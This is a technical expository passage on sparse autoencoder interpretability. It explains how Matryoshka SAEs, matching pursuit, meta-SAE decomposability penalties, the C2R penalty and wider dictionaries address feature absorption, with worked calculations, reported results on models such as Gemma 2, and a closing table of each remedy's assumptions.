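Matryoshka SAEs take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and choose several dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, the first $m_2$ must do the same, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

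$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\|x - b - \sum_{j \le m_i} z_j w_j\Big\|^2.$$

Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent, the outer one adds the child's, and both have an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. If the parent's latent stops firing on $p + c$, the outer dictionary's loss falls by 0.056, as in the earlier calculation for a joint atom. But the inner dictionary then reconstructs nothing and its loss rises by 0.90, so absorption increases the total loss.

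Nesting protects against absorption only when the parent and child are at different levels. If both are in the innermost dictionary, every term of the loss includes both latents, and the loss favours absorption as much as in an ordinary SAE. Nesting can also discourage latents that each represent the sum of a colour and a shape, depending on the dictionary sizes. With three colours and three shapes, an inner dictionary of six latents can reconstruct all nine combinations if it has one latent for each colour and each shape, whereas six latents for whole combinations would miss three. Nine inner latents can cover every combination, so the usual argument for sums applies again.

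Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic tree of features in 20 dimensions, with one latent for each feature. In the ordinary SAE, the parents' latents went silent when their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active, and the atoms matched the true features apart from small errors. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest of which was 2,048. They compared these with BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch. The results for 40 active latents were:

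| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. Its atoms also had less in common with each other. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in a Matryoshka SAE's atoms and 55% of the variance in a BatchTopK SAE's atoms. On models trained to play board games, where researchers know which board features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

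The Matryoshka SAE also had the best F1 score in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, though it reconstructed the activations poorly. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that nesting mainly reduces "hard" absorption, in which the parent's latent stops firing, and leaves SAEs vulnerable to a softer form.

Chanin and colleagues point out that the inner dictionaries also create a problem, because each one is a narrow SAE and so hedges by mixing parts of missing features into its atoms. They tested this with a parent feature and three child features, each of which fired on 15% of the parent's inputs. If the inner dictionary has one latent and trains without regard to the outer dictionary, the hedging formula given earlier for narrow SAEs puts its atom along $p + 0.15(c_1 + c_2 + c_3)$, about 15° from the parent.

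Hedging adds the child features to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts them. To balance these effects, Chanin and colleagues multiply the inner dictionary's loss by a weight $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the model is an ordinary SAE and shows absorption, and at very large $\beta$ it shows hedging. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two effects nearly cancelled in the toy model, and the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. This experiment started from the correct solution, so it shows that training stays near the true features but doesn't show that training can find them.

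The best weight also depends on how often each child fires. When the three children fired on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was $\beta = 0.17$, but the parent's latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged towards the most common one. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost of five had a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on detecting concepts, on splitting and on one test of removing individual concepts. More equal weights did better on a similar removal test, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

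### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, picks them in sequence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, use it as the encoder of an SAE:

1. Set the residual $r$ to the activation $x$.
2. Find the atom $w_j$ with the largest inner product $w_j \cdot r$.
3. Add this number to latent $j$ and subtract $(w_j \cdot r)\,w_j$ from the residual.
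4. Repeat until the residual is small enough or the algorithm reaches its limit on steps.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits hierarchies in which child features are perpendicular to their parents but may overlap with their siblings. Once the algorithm has subtracted the parent, it can look for the child in the residual.

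The test used a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which siblings never fired together. When the siblings' directions were perpendicular or had a correlation of 0.3, matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the overlaps. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but lost most of the overlap. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs, but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true features did not have. Hedging could explain these negative overlaps, because if the parent's atom already contains an average of its children, each child's atom has to subtract the others.

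The sequence of steps favours the true features $p$ and $c$ over an absorbed dictionary, with atoms $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, only when strengths vary. The algorithm reconstructs the activation $p + c$ in one step with the absorbed dictionary and in two with the true features. If the parent fires at 1 and the child at 1.5, the true features still reconstruct the activation in two steps. With the absorbed dictionary, the algorithm picks $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ first and leaves the residual $0.25(c - p)$. This has no positive inner product with either atom, so the algorithm cannot improve the reconstruction.

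In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the strengths varied around an average of 1.5. Unlike the other SAEs, the matching-pursuit SAE also had tied weights and continued until the residual was small, while the others had to match a target number of active latents. The comparison therefore doesn't show that choosing latents in sequence prevented absorption.

Superposition can also cause matching pursuit to choose the wrong features. In the pentagon, $v_1 + v_3 = 0.618\,v_2$, so given the input $v_1 + v_3$, matching pursuit chooses $v_2$ and stops, even with the correct atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a related problem in their benchmark, where matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but poor F1 scores. When they used fewer dimensions for the same number of features, over a range of 256 to 1,536 dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but matched fewer of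 the true features. A more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction. The higher reconstruction scores that Costa and colleagues report on four vision models are therefore weak evidence that the atoms are correct.

### Penalising atoms that share directions

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE to discourage atoms that are easy to rebuild from a few shared directions. If $\hat w_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of atom $w_i$, the main SAE's loss includes the extra term

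$$\lambda_2 \cdot \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|w_i - \hat w_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE to fit the new atoms.

This gives a reason to prefer $c$. If many children have absorbed the same parent, $p$ is a useful direction for the meta-SAE to learn. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p$ as the only relevant meta-atom, the exponential is 0.61 for $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and 0.37 for $c$. However, it reaches its maximum of 1 for the parent's own atom, even though that atom is correct.

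Levinson trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, together with a meta-SAE with 1,800. These are the changes relative to the same SAE without the penalty, at the best of nine settings:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between the firing of two latents, ignoring sign | −7.5% |
| Score for how well descriptions of latents predict their firing | +7.6% (0.230 to 0.248) |
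| Reconstruction error | +9.3% |
| Increase in the language model's loss when it uses the reconstructions | 3.1% instead of 2.5% |

The strongest penalty tested made the reconstruction much worse and increased the correlations. On Gemma 2 9B, the setting that worked best on GPT-2 improved the description score by 8.6%, but training had not fully converged.

The fall in correlation is poor evidence that the method separates features that fire together, because correctly separated latents for such features should be correlated. Suppose fur and ears each appear on 10% of inputs and together on 5%. Separate latents for fur and ears have a correlation of 0.44. If a dictionary instead has three latents, for fur alone, ears alone and both together, they never fire at the same time, and each pair has a correlation of −0.05. Judging by low correlation would therefore favor the second dictionary, even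 though its latent for both together is a composed direction.

Levinson's examples also concern a different kind of mixing, between meanings that rarely apply to the same word. Without the penalty, one latent on Gemma fired for both edible and browser cookies, while with it, separate latents covered food and web privacy. The original latent was therefore not a sum of features that often fire together. It might even have represented a single feature for the word "cookies", with other features for the context, in which case the new latents would be the combinations.

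Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, penalise similar atoms in a way that depends on when their latents fire. For two latents, they start from

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s z_1(s)^2} + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s z_2(s)^2},$$

where $s$ runs over the inputs in a training batch. Unlike an L1 penalty, which looks at each input separately, this one can favour a parent that fires consistently. With 20 inputs that contain only the parent and five that contain both features, it is 7.24 for the true features and 7.63 for the absorbed dictionary. The order reverses if the parent fires with the child more often than alone.

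The full penalty avoids this reversal by multiplying each pair's term by the squared cosine between its atoms, so perpendicular atoms incur no penalty. Jin and colleagues report that the penalty reduces splitting and absorption without worsening reconstructions. They derive a condition under which their two-latent penalty discourages absorption, and find that the condition held in 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in SAEs with 65,536 latents. But to apply the penalty to a whole dictionary, they assume that distinct features are nearly perpendicular. Correlated features 60° apart would incur a penalty even in a perfect dictionary.

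### Making the dictionary wider

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that SAEs with enough width and the right sparsity may recover parent and child features without a special architecture. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ source features with well-separated directions. If the features occur in every combination of $K$ and their strengths vary enough, any smaller dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ atoms.

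They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which is convenient until the person has to describe a tree in a field. Their second theorem is that a dictionary with too few atoms should still approximately recover the most common features, as long as each feature in a pair sometimes fires without the other. A third theorem extends this to hierarchies, with an adjustment. The theory therefore predicts that a parent feature may disappear as an SAE grows and return when the SAE grows further.

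Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. At every level of three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), one of the two largest sizes recovered the features best, although some parent features became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then easier again.

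This is the strongest recent evidence that wider SAEs don't always lose the latents for parent features. It is consistent with the higher absorption rates that the first-letter study found in wider SAEs, since those SAEs could be at the intermediate stage. A parent's latent can also return while the children's atoms still contain part of the parent's direction.

Unlike the earlier arguments for sums, the theory limits the number of active latents to $K$ but does not favor using fewer. With $K = 2$, both dictionaries in the parent-and-child test are therefore equally good when the strengths are equal. If the strengths vary, the result depends on how weak the parent can be while the child is strong, as in partial absorption. For example, if the parent's strength is always at least 0.3 times the child's, an atom along $c + 0.3p$ works as well as $c$. The theorems of Peng and colleagues also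 concern dictionaries with nearly the lowest possible loss, and Plascencia's synthetic experiments suggest that training may not reach a loss that low.

### What each remedy assumes

All these methods need something beyond the activations 0, $p$ and $p + c$ to choose $c$:

| Remedy | What favours $c$ over $p + c$ | A case in which this misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | Perpendicular atoms, and a parent that often fires alone | True features 60° apart |
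| Matryoshka SAE | A parent in a smaller dictionary than its child | A parent that usually fires with the same child, so that the inner atom is close to their sum |
| Matching pursuit | Perpendicular atoms and varying strengths | Two features whose sum points along a third |
| Decomposability penalty | Atoms with no common components | An "Einstein" feature that the network places near "scientist" |
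| Penalty on similar latents (C2R) | Nearly perpendicular features | Related features with similar directions |
| Wider dictionary | No reward for using fewer latents, and a parent that is sometimes very weak | A parent and child that always fire in the same proportion |

The hierarchy may also be wrong. The activations 0, $p$ and $p + c$ could come from two features that never fire together, one pointing along $p$ and firing at strength 1, the other pointing along $p + c$ and firing at strength 1.41. They might represent two similar breeds of dog whose directions are 45° apart. In that case, the dictionary that seemed to show absorption is correct, and $c$ is not a feature.

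A method that recovers $c$ when there is a parent and a child will also return $c$ when there are two separate breeds, because the training data are the same in both cases. Varying strengths can help distinguish the cases. A parent and child that vary independently fill a wedge, while two features that never fire together stay on two lines. When the strengths always keep the same proportion, an analyst needs evidence from outside the activations.
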